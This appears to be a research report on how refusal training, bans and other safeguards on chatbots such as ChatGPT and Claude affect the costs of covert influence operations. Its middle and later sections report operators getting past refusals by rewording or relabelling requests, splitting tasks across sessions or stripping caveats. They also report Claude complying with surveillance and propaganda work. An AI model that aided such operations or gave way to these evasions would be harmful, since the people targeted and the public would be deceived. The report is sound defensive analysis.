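# Which safeguards on consumer AI models slow down influence operations

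## How influence operations work and where they use AI models

An influence operation is a deceptive effort to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The people who run one, called operators, may work for a state, a party or a paying client. Many operators now write, translate and plan with consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies publish takedown reports, which describe operations whose accounts they have banned. Much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from those reports.

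An influence operation differs from open propaganda because it hides its source. A government that argues its case through a broadcaster carrying its name is making open propaganda, and the audience can discount the message because it knows the source. A party that asks for votes under its own name is campaigning, even if a chatbot wrote the leaflet. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) likewise defines influence operations as efforts in which the people responsible do not reveal their true identity or intentions. An influence operation's content may be true or false. The operators in the Russian campaign promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including some real scholarship under the wrong author's name.

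### The Russian state-media desks

Some cases are borderline influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes four accounts whose users used Claude to produce news for Russian state media. Anthropic tracks the four together as GTG-24015. GTG is its label for groups that misuse its models.

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles in Russian from opinion polls, Moldovan and Romanian press coverage, and the opposition's online posts. The articles ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. The same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor with links to Russia used Claude to write up material from Telegram channels in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik en Español. An employee of a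 state-owned outlet produced tickers, screen captions and voiceover scripts from newswires, the Defence Ministry and Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

Sputnik and RT are open about being Russian, but their AI-assisted propaganda became deceptive as it spread. A chain of outlets repeated the same story until it looked independently confirmed, and some of the Spanish material went to a Telegram channel that posed as local commentary. Anthropic's definition of influence operations can include such cases because it treats concealing the origin as typical rather than essential.

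### The stages of an operation

Investigators usually describe an operation as a chain of steps. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) lists ten phases. Operators acquire assets (an email address, a SIM card, an office), disguise them, gather information, plan, test a platform's defences, evade detection, post at random, post to a chosen audience, break into other people's accounts, and try to survive a takedown. Few operations go through all ten. The list is useful in practice because breaking any one link disrupts at least part of the operation. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) notes that the steps overlap and run in parallel, so the chain is not a strict sequence.

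Five broad stages are enough to show where an influence operation uses a chatbot: planning, writing and translation, creating fake accounts and websites, distribution, and reporting to superiors or clients.

Planning means choosing the target, the audience and the message. The Russian desks seem to have needed little help with it. They already had professional editors, and Anthropic describes Claude as a sub-editor added to an existing pipeline. Other operators asked for much more help. Users working in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals and databases of targets, work that Anthropic believes would otherwise take a fully staffed office. Operators whom Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies.

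The Russian desks relied on Claude most at the writing and translation stage. A single staffer could turn a source in one language into finished copy in another, in the outlet's house style. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Other operations mainly used Claude to produce more content. A Kenyan operator requested political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comments. A network that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, LKM Company, had Claude rewrite the same news story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences.

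Readers have trouble recognising AI-generated text. In a study by Loth and colleagues, 504 people judged news fragments and recognised AI-generated content 58.4 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 50. The study used older models such as GPT-4o, and text from newer ones is probably harder to spot. Labs can also miss influence operations, because many of the requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating texts, modifying code and creating a website in a "gray zone", because the same prompt could come from an operator or from anybody else.

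In the third stage, operators set up places to publish the text and invent authors for it. LKM's network had about 70 fake news sites with made-up journalists, a matching X account for each site, and more than 250 other accounts to comment on the articles. Operators use chatbots at this stage for writing software as much as for writing text. The Malaysian platform's builders used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make dashboards for running about a thousand fake X accounts, each with a "warm-up" period of normal-looking behaviour before use. One group in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social platforms. The state-media desks could skip most of this work because they had real newsrooms.

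Chatbots have helped influence operations least with distribution. Ben Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024) that an operator can generate plenty of content and still struggle without a credible way to put it in front of people. A later case gives this some support. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven tweets that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated with one prompt. Investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. The most viewed drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed drew 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the writing is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

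This is also why the Russian desks matter more than their size suggests. Their copy went straight to established outlets, and Anthropic found the widest authentic reach among its cases where state media distributed the content. But the results it could match ranged from a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views to a script that aired.

AI models sometimes deliver an influence operation's messages as well as write them. Operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live conversations with his contacts. Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods without an operator directing them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a case from October 2026 in which Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked fake video about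 a US Senate candidate.

The last stage is office work, such as reporting progress to bosses or clients. In a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that demanded 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish periodic status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers internal reporting in both a Russian and an Iranian operation. Anthropic does not mention any such reports from the state-media desks. These documents are unusually valuable to investigators because they can describe work done without the lab's model. The Chinese status reports referred to hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts,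 most of which OpenAI could not otherwise have connected to the user.

### Who the operators are

State bodies include police forces, ministries and propaganda institutes, such as the Chinese and Iranian users above. They have their own staff and budgets, and some can run AI models on their own machines, so losing an account at one company may not stop them.

State media outlets, such as the four Russian desks, already have trained editors and an audience. Banning them from an AI model takes away cheap labour but does not shrink their audience.

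Influence-for-hire means influence operations sold as a commercial service by marketing or technology firms. LKM's network changed its politics depending on who was paying, and the operators of the Malaysian platform marketed it as a "military-grade" product for political operations. Such firms have a trading name and customers to lose, so public exposure might hurt them more than it hurts a ministry, though this is a guess based on their position. Some have carried on after being exposed. In *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), OpenAI reports banning accounts from a Russian operation, apparently the work of a marketing company, that it had already exposed a year earlier.

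Lone activists and other individuals depend on the model most. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh wrote a program that had Claude produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts, all favouring the Awami League party. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved. A single ban could have stopped the operation's output if the operator had not been rotating through 29 Claude accounts.

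### Closed and open-weight models

ChatGPT and Claude are closed models, which people can use only through the maker's app or its API, the interface that lets software send requests to a model. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can monitor, limit and ban its users. An open-weight model has files that anyone can download and run. Once operators run it on their own computers, the maker can no longer monitor its use or ban them. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, are open-weight models, and the status reports from the Chinese user referred to local copies of both. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small open-weight models suit operators who care more about deniability and persistence than about the best possible output.

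An operator who loses access to a closed model can carry on with another model, account or method. This is called displacement. The simplest form is a return after a ban, in which the operator opens new accounts on the same service. Moving to a different model has a switching cost, which is the money, time and quality the operator loses.

### The Breakout Scale

Labs rate how far an operation spread on a six-step scale that Nimmo devised in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out the categories:

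1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social platforms and reaches several communities.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

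Analysts can apply the scale quickly, from evidence anyone can check. But it measures spread, which is a loose proxy for influence. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The scale also fits some operations badly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points to those that work by building relationships and joining communities, which don't need wide exposure. For example, Anthropic put the Telegram impersonation in Category Two, although the operators had used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic did not rate the Russian desks.

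### What a lab can see, and where each safeguard acts

A social platform usually sees an operation once its posts are circulating. An AI lab can see it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting text. Anthropic presents this as a chance to stop operations before they find an audience. That is sometimes true, but LKM's network had already published at least 8,913 articles, and copy from the Russian desks had already aired.

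A lab also cannot see how text is used outside its service. Anthropic, for example, could not work out what share of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude. Platforms see the accounts and posts but not the prompts behind them, so labs and platforms share tips. A lead from Meta started one of OpenAI's investigations into a Russian operation in Africa, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator.

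The main safeguards act at different points along the way:

- Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests, and it acts when an operator asks for a plan, a text or a piece of code.
- Usage policies forbid covert influence work, and labs enforce them with bans and with classifiers (automated screening tools that flag text or behaviour likely to break the rules) at any stage where the operator uses the model.
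- Rate limits cap how much one account can request in a given time, which bears mainly on bulk writing.
- Country blocks close a service to users in places such as Russia and Iran, before planning begins.
- Identity checks ask users for proof of who they are, such as a working phone number, usually at sign-up.
- Watermarks are hidden statistical or visual patterns that mark content as made by a given model; they go in at the writing stage and become useful during distribution, if someone looks for them.
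- Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records how it was made, and it too goes in at creation and helps during distribution, provided it is still attached.
- Takedown reports act on fake accounts, websites and distribution, by giving other companies and researchers indicators, meaning traces such as a domain, account name or phrase that they can search for.

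## What an operation pays for and how a safeguard can raise the price

A safeguard slows an operation down only if it makes something the operator needs more expensive, slower or riskier to get. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares estimates of what an operator pays to have people write posts, to have a language model draft them, and to use a language model whose maker monitors for abuse. It covers short social media posts and leaves out accounts, websites and the staff who run them, which may well cost more than the writing.

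### What a post costs

A writer who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs an operation w/L dollars a post. Musser took ranges for w and L from press reports on Russian troll farms, which offered between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected between 5 and 25 posts an hour. The average cost over those ranges is $0.44 a post.

With a language model, the same person prompts and checks instead of writing. The cost of one usable post becomes:

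(w/(αL) + IC) / p

Here α is how many times faster the person can get and check a draft than write a post. IC is the price of running the model once, and p is the share of drafts that are good enough to post, perhaps after a light edit. The language model saves money when the result is less than w/L. IC is tiny (between $0.0006 and $0.024), so the condition is roughly p > 1/α. Someone who can check four drafts in the time it takes to write one post breaks even if one draft in four is usable.

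The hardest input to estimate is α. Musser had no data on propagandists at work, so the estimate relied on studies of programmers using coding assistants, which suggested a range from 2 to 10. Across 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, the average break-even point was 25 per cent usable drafts, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 51. If 75 per cent of drafts are usable, the operator saves about $3 million over ten million posts, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Twitter's data releases suggest that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each passed ten million posts before 2022.

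Putting the averages of the input ranges back into the formula reproduces both headline results. The break-even point is 24 per cent. A post costs $0.44 by hand and about $0.13 with a language model when 75 per cent of its drafts are usable, which is the saving of "up to 70%" in the paper's abstract. With the same averages, the saving would reach 77 per cent if every draft were usable, so 70% isn't a hard limit.

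### What monitoring adds

A lab that watches its users adds another cost. Let λ be the chance that any one draft gets the operator caught, and P the cost of getting going again after a ban. The expected cost of a usable post is then:

(w/(αL) + IC + Pλ) / p

Musser put P, the penalty each time an operator is caught, at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average. If the operator's only alternative is to write by hand, monitoring adds little cost while λ, the chance of catching a given output, is below 0.1 per cent. The cost climbs as λ rises, and somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent the operator does better to give up the language model. If 75 per cent of the model's drafts are usable, this happens at about 4 per cent.

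What an operator loses when caught (P) matters as much as the chance of detection (λ). If a banned operator can open a new account for free, no detection rate is high enough to deter them. A subscription fee raises P because each ban forfeits the fee. In one of the paper's examples, an operator can choose between a $20-a-month version of ChatGPT whose drafts are all usable and a free version with 85 per cent usable drafts. The free version becomes the better choice once the chance of detection passes 0.09 per cent per draft.

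An operator who can download an open-weight model has a much better fallback than writing by hand. Write p₁ for the closed model's share of usable drafts and p₂ for the open-weight model's. Ignoring set-up costs, the operator stays with the closed model as long as:

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The right-hand side is the cost of producing and checking one draft, times the closed model's percentage lead in quality. If the open-weight model is 90 per cent as good, the operator switches to it once monitoring adds more than about one cent a draft. Musser estimates that monitoring can then add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, compared with as much as $3.5 million when there is no open-weight model. The paper later gives a figure of $740,000 for a case where 70 per cent of the open-weight model's drafts are usable, compared with 75 per cent of the closed model's.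 But the formula gives about $96,000 on the paper's own averages, so the lower estimate is safer.

Switching to an open-weight model also has a set-up cost, which discourages small operations from leaving closed models. Musser assumes that $600 is enough to adapt an open-weight model to match a closed one that produces 85 per cent usable drafts. If the closed model's maker catches one draft in a thousand, the operation recovers the $600 after roughly 130,000 posts. A smaller operation does better to stay with the closed model and accept the bans. Training a new model from scratch, at an assumed $4.6 million, pays off only beyond 410 million posts.

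### The ceiling on any safeguard

The same reasoning works for other safeguards and other alternatives. Let A be what the operator would spend using a closed model with no safeguards, and S the extra cost that the safeguards impose. Let B be the running cost of the best alternative, whether that is a rival lab's model, an open-weight model or a room full of writers, and F the one-off cost of moving to it. The operator stays while A + S is less than B + F. So the most that safeguards can add is:

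S = (B − A) + F

This is the switching cost. Beyond it, a stricter safeguard costs the operator nothing more, because the operator has left.

Most safeguards on consumer models fit this formula. Refusal training lowers p, because some requests produce nothing, and probably also α, because rewording a request takes time. Monitoring raises λ. Identity checks raise P, because each new account is harder to open. Rate limits force an operator to hold more accounts, and country blocks add the price of a VPN or a foreign phone number. The ceiling applies to all of these costs, because an operator can escape them by switching.

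A watermark may make text less useful, but it doesn't raise the cost of producing it, and an operator can avoid it by switching to a model that has none. A takedown report can ruin websites and accounts that the operator has already paid for, and switching models afterwards doesn't restore them.

The ceiling may be less firm than the algebra implies. The algebra assumes that operators compare suppliers, and many may not. In April 2023 a researcher found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message as tweets, and operators that careless were probably not comparing suppliers. Musser suggests that a refusal or a quick ban might make such operators give up on language models altogether. The ceiling also applies only to costs that operators can foresee. An operator that loses months of work to an unexpected ban may lose more than it would have spent on switching earlier.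 And the ceiling rises if rival labs adopt the same checks, because B then rises too, at least until an open-weight model becomes the cheapest alternative.

### The French network, priced

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind some 70 fake news sites, makes a useful test case because Anthropic counted its articles: at least 8,913, in about 20 languages. Its spending is not public. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

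- Claude drafted all 8,913 articles, and each ran to between 500 and 800 words.
- A person would charge $15 for such an article in any language and take an hour over it. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, use this price, which comes from a 2017 report on a Chinese content service.
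- A person can check a draft in ten minutes (so α is 6, the middle of the range above), and three drafts in four are usable.
- Each draft takes 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions and source text and 2,500 tokens of output. The API price is $5 per million tokens in and $25 per million out. This is a guess at what a premium model costs in late 2026 and not a quoted price.

| How LKM might have produced 8,913 articles | Working | Estimated cost |
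|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 8,913 × $15 | $134,000 |
| Claude drafts and people check | 8,913 × ($2.50 + $0.0825) ÷ 0.75 | $31,000 |
| Claude drafts and nobody checks | 8,913 × $0.0825 | $735 |

LKM was probably closer to the bottom row than the middle one. Anthropic found that LKM's prompts required a fixed, machine-readable structure, exact character limits, and three or four internal links per article, so that a program could publish the results automatically. Even at four times the assumed API price, the bottom row would come to less than $3,000.

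Williams and colleagues estimated even lower costs with older language models. By their estimate, 300 articles would cost $0.30 through Google's Gemini API, or $9 on a rented machine running Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. At those rates, LKM's whole output would have cost about $9 with Gemini or $267 with Llama. The estimate for human writers is less certain, because $15 would buy little work from a French journalist. At $50 an article, the total would be about $446,000.

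If human writers had been LKM's only alternative, safeguards on Claude could have added about $103,000 to the cost of checked articles before the firm gave up on the model. That ceiling would be much lower if LKM could switch to an open-weight model that produced 90 per cent as many usable drafts. The extra checking would cost about $3,400, and moving the system across would cost $2,000 if it took a programmer 40 hours at $50 an hour, so the ceiling would fall to about $5,400. If nobody was checking the articles, it would be little more than the $2,000 for the move. The real gap between the models may be wider or narrower than 10 per cent, but it would have to be very wide to bring the ceiling back near $103,000.

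The ban alone probably cost LKM little. Anthropic reports removing one account, and opening a new one might take two hours of work, or $30 in labour. On the assumptions above, the network needed about 12,000 drafts, so one removal means the chance of detection was below 0.01 per cent per draft. That is far below the level at which monitoring starts to matter in the cost model.

The investigation that came with the ban could have cost LKM much more. LKM's 70 sites looked like independent newsrooms but ran from one shared deployment, and Anthropic gave other companies the identifier for that deployment. If those companies acted on it, LKM would have had to replace the sites whichever language model it used next. At an assumed $12 each, 70 new domain names would cost $840, slightly more than the cost of all the unchecked text, not counting the fake accounts.

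It is also unclear how much of the text LKM's clients were paying for. Anthropic suspects one or more of them had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but could not confirm this. It counted 318 articles on the Congo, less than 4 per cent of the total. People could have written those for under $5,000. Some of the rest carried political slants for other countries, but much of it may have served only to make the sites look like working newsrooms.

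### How much the text matters

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, shows what an operation gains when it starts using a language model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied the site, whose main job was to give invented stories a respectable-looking source. One of these stories, that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. The site's other articles were largely there to make it look genuine.

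Until September 2023, DC Weekly copied those articles word for word from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, an American site, and replaced their names with its own. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the operators carelessly published some of the language model's notes, including a note that GPT-3 had generated the article. They also used GPT-3 to score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to run.

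Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the periods before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The true increase may be larger, because the researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline and left out a lull just before the change. Topics also became more varied, with a standard measure of diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45 and much more coverage of guns and crime.

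They then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch to AI. Both sets moved readers towards the articles' main claims. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

So DC Weekly got more articles on more subjects, and each one worked about as well as before. The study doesn't show how much money this saved, because the site's costs are unknown and there may have been other, unseen changes at the same time. But it does show a problem with the cost model, because DC Weekly's alternative to AI was copying, which costs almost nothing. An operator like this who loses access to a language model can go back to copying instead of hiring writers. They would have to accept a narrower range of stories and a higher risk of discovery, since anyone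 can trace a copied article by searching for a sentence from it. The most a safeguard can add to this kind of operator's costs is therefore even lower.

In the case OpenAI calls Operation "Fish Food", views of Rybar's tweets varied widely, which suggests that more text is of limited use without an audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, and restrictions on ChatGPT don't reduce that number.

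The same investigation also revealed some of Rybar's prices. One user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for clients, including running X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Producing as much text as LKM's entire output would use about 0.1 per cent of that budget if a language model wrote it unchecked, and 22 per cent if people wrote it. OpenAI found no sign that the African plans went ahead on the ground.

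The Chinese police-linked user's reports support the same conclusion. According to one of them, the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3 per cent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. At the cost model's average of $0.44 a post, writing all 50,000 by hand would cost about $22,000, or roughly $150 for each post that drew that much response. Russian wages are a poor guide to what Chinese police earn, but a state body with hundreds of staff on this work could afford that, and doubling the cost would probably not have changed much.

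Operators could instead use chatbots to argue with people directly, which looks more effective, at least at first. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. But when the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

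These were open attempts to persuade, but an influence operation usually has to hide its purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

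The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. The experiment is limited as evidence about influence operations because it covered one economic policy and didn't test fake news sites or hundreds of accounts that all seem to agree. It also provides little evidence about cases like the Telegram impersonation of an Iranian activist, where the targets already trusted the person they thought they were talking to.

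This suggests that a safeguard that only makes text more expensive will rarely determine whether an operation reaches anyone, though it could limit how many sites and languages a small team can maintain. A few freelancers could have written LKM's Congo articles, but thousands of articles in 20 languages would have been a serious expense.

### What counts as evidence of a higher cost

The most direct evidence is what operators do after a block. If it raised their costs, they should come back later, post less, write worse or settle for a weaker language model. But after a ban, the lab can no longer see what the operator does. The operation could have stopped, moved elsewhere or hidden itself better. Labs can most easily count operators who return to the same service, so their own records will tend to miss those who switch to other models. Even when an operator does return, the effect of a block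 can be hard to judge. OpenAI reports that in mid-October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and that the user returned at the end of the month with a status report on that campaign. The refusal may have delayed the unit by two weeks or not at all.

Operators' own documents can fill some of these gaps, because they describe budgets, staff and work on other companies' models. But the people who write them usually want to impress a boss or a client. Anthropic could not verify the millions of engagements that the Malaysian platform's dashboard credited to its fake accounts. Rybar's $600,000 comes from a proposal, and nothing shows that anyone paid it. Labs also see only the documents that operators choose to paste into a chatbot. An admission of failure, like the Chinese unit's count of its few successful posts, is more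 believable than a boast because the writer had little reason to invent it.

Market prices are harder to exaggerate. If identity checks work, for example, verified accounts should become more expensive on the black market. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to safeguards, and buyers may not pay the advertised price. Almost no prices are public for influence-for-hire. Musser cites an estimate that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, but that total doesn't show how much was spent on text. What LKM charged its clients is unknown.

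Cost models can estimate what an operator would have spent without the safeguard, which the other evidence can't, but their inputs are weak. The wages and writing speeds in Musser's model come from a handful of reports on Russian operations, and the estimates of what monitoring can cost an operator with an open-weight alternative span three orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out quality, although fluent translation removes the clumsy phrasing that used to give foreign operators away. The LKM estimates also depend heavily on their inputs. The cost of checked articles ranges from $19,000 to $90,000 depending on the assumed speed of checking.

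## Refusal training

When a model refuses a request, the operator has to reword it, do the work by hand or take it to another model, each of which takes time or effort. This often slows operators down only a little, because most of their requests look like ordinary office work.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. At that stage it will continue almost any prompt, including a request for propaganda. The developer then trains it to behave like an assistant, and refusals come from this later training. Staff write a policy on what the model should decline, and collect both requests it should decline and requests it should answer. Some training examples pair a request with a good answer, which may be a refusal. In others, people or another model compare two answers, and training makes the preferred one more likely. Testers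 then look for ways to get past the refusals, and the developer uses what they find in the next round of training.

Refusal training gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of banned requests. The model's answer to a new request depends on what it learned from similar ones, so rewording the request can change the answer.

How often a model refuses depends heavily on the developer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that a model's size did not affect how often it refused politically sensitive requests. A small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused far more often than much larger models. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, refused least, probably because Mistral had given it no explicit safety training.

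Refusals are fairly reliable when the harm is plain from the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested models on harmful requests and found that they complied fully or partly with 21 per cent. They did not comply with 95 per cent of requests about violent crime and 92 per cent of those about sex crimes, but the share was only 47 per cent for specialised advice, presumably because a harmful request for advice looks much like a harmless one.

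### Why influence work gets through

Refusal training has the same problem with influence operations. A press officer and a troll farm may both ask a model to translate, shorten or polish a political post. The text becomes deceptive only later, when 50 fake accounts post it as their own opinion. Anthropic found that a Kenyan operator who ordered political posts in batches of 50 used the same template, word for word, to promote shops.

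A developer could train the model to refuse more requests that look like part of an influence operation, but it would probably turn away far more ordinary users than operators, because operators are rare among the people who write about politics. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to polish a political post comes from an operator. A model that refused 90 per cent of operators' requests and only 1 per cent of everyone else's would be performing very well, but it would still turn away about 111 ordinary requests for each one from an operator. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but the true share is surely small.

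Some failures to refuse are harder to excuse because the operator stated the purpose in the prompt. The Kenyan operator, for example, asked for posts that looked spontaneous. Anthropic traced another operation, against the Muslim Brotherhood, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator gave Claude standing instructions that described a coordinated campaign to dismantle the movement worldwide, and reused them across hundreds of sessions. Better training could plausibly get models to refuse requests like these, but it can do much less about a request to fix the grammar of a paragraph.

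### The plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi

In the best-documented refusal in an influence operation, ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese police. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister soon afterwards. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

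The user already had a plan in six parts, which OpenAI describes in detail:

- post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them
- criticise her position on immigration, partly through complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
- use fake accounts and recruited local internet users to stir up discontent over the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
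- direct anger at American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spread favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered all six topics but Inner Mongolia. According to the report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI does not mention a refusal of this later request.

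OpenAI then searched for the hashtag and found small numbers of posts on X, on Blogspot and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artwork, starting in late October. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about American beef. Few people saw them. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no likes, replies or shares. A YouTube channel created on 27 October posted the same video of Takaichi three times, and by 28 November none of its videos had more than four views.

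In Savov's Bloomberg article *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said she was not familiar with the case and saw no basis for the accusation.

The refusal does not explain the campaign's failure. The user had already written most of the plan, so ChatGPT withheld only advice on improving it. The unit also had hundreds of staff and its own local AI models. The social media platforms probably did more damage to the campaign. The user reported that they took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. Those removals also mean OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign.

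The refusal may have lowered the quality of the operators' work. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag, which suggests the original had sounded wrong to native speakers. A good language model might have caught this. But OpenAI doesn't say how the operators chose either hashtag, and they may have used another model both times.

The second request was more useful to investigators because it gave OpenAI a rare hashtag to search for and a description of what the operators had done. If the refusal had driven the user away for good, OpenAI would have seen the plan but had no way to tell whether anyone had carried it out.

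### The Malaysian election platform

In the Takaichi case, the user took the refused task elsewhere. The builders of the Malaysian election platform instead kept using Claude and changed their requests. Anthropic linked these builders to the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri.

The platform had about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*. The site rewrote real Malaysian reporting under invented bylines and republished stories from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without attribution. The voter profiles concentrated on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The builders also produced dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups.

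Claude refused some of the builders' requests, or did only part of what they asked. It identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation, and it objected to language that openly described a psychological operation. The builders then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability. Claude found nothing in its own research to support the allegations against named people, but the builders generated them anyway.

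The milder wording worked partly because so much of the project was software. Code that imports census data or displays the performance of many accounts has many legitimate uses, so once the builders removed the words that revealed their purpose, the requests contained little that would trigger a refusal. Anthropic doesn't say how many refusals there were or how long the rewording took, so the delay could have been minutes or weeks. Anthropic's internal detection systems eventually found the account, and the company banned the user. By then the news site and the fake accounts existed, although Anthropic found no sign that they had reached a real audience.

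Claude objected to a political test for radio staff, but an operator in the Central African Republic got round the objection by relabelling the test in neutral terms.

Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in three surveillance cases involving Chinese security operations. In one, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. In another, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention.

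The same pattern appears in two of Anthropic's Iranian cases. Claude refused explicit requests from two security units for profiling and propaganda, but it wrote much of the surveillance software they wanted. It also refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from a separate Iranian user who was developing malware, but the safeguards were less consistent once that user split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions. Malware is easier to recognise than propaganda, so there is little reason to expect the safeguards to work better when an influence operator divides up a campaign.

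### What the tests measured

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which cases to publish, so their reports can't show how often models refuse. Researchers have measured this by sending the same requests to many models.

In 2024, Williams and colleagues sent 2,200 prompts for an imaginary British election operation to 13 models. Half concerned false voting information, such as a changed polling date, and the rest claims about 50 real members of parliament. The prompts asked for the opening of a news story, a social media profile, a tweet or a reply. Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than 10 per cent of the prompts in any part of the test. Overall, the 13 models refused 12.4 per cent of the prompts about politicians and 6.8 per cent of those about voting information.

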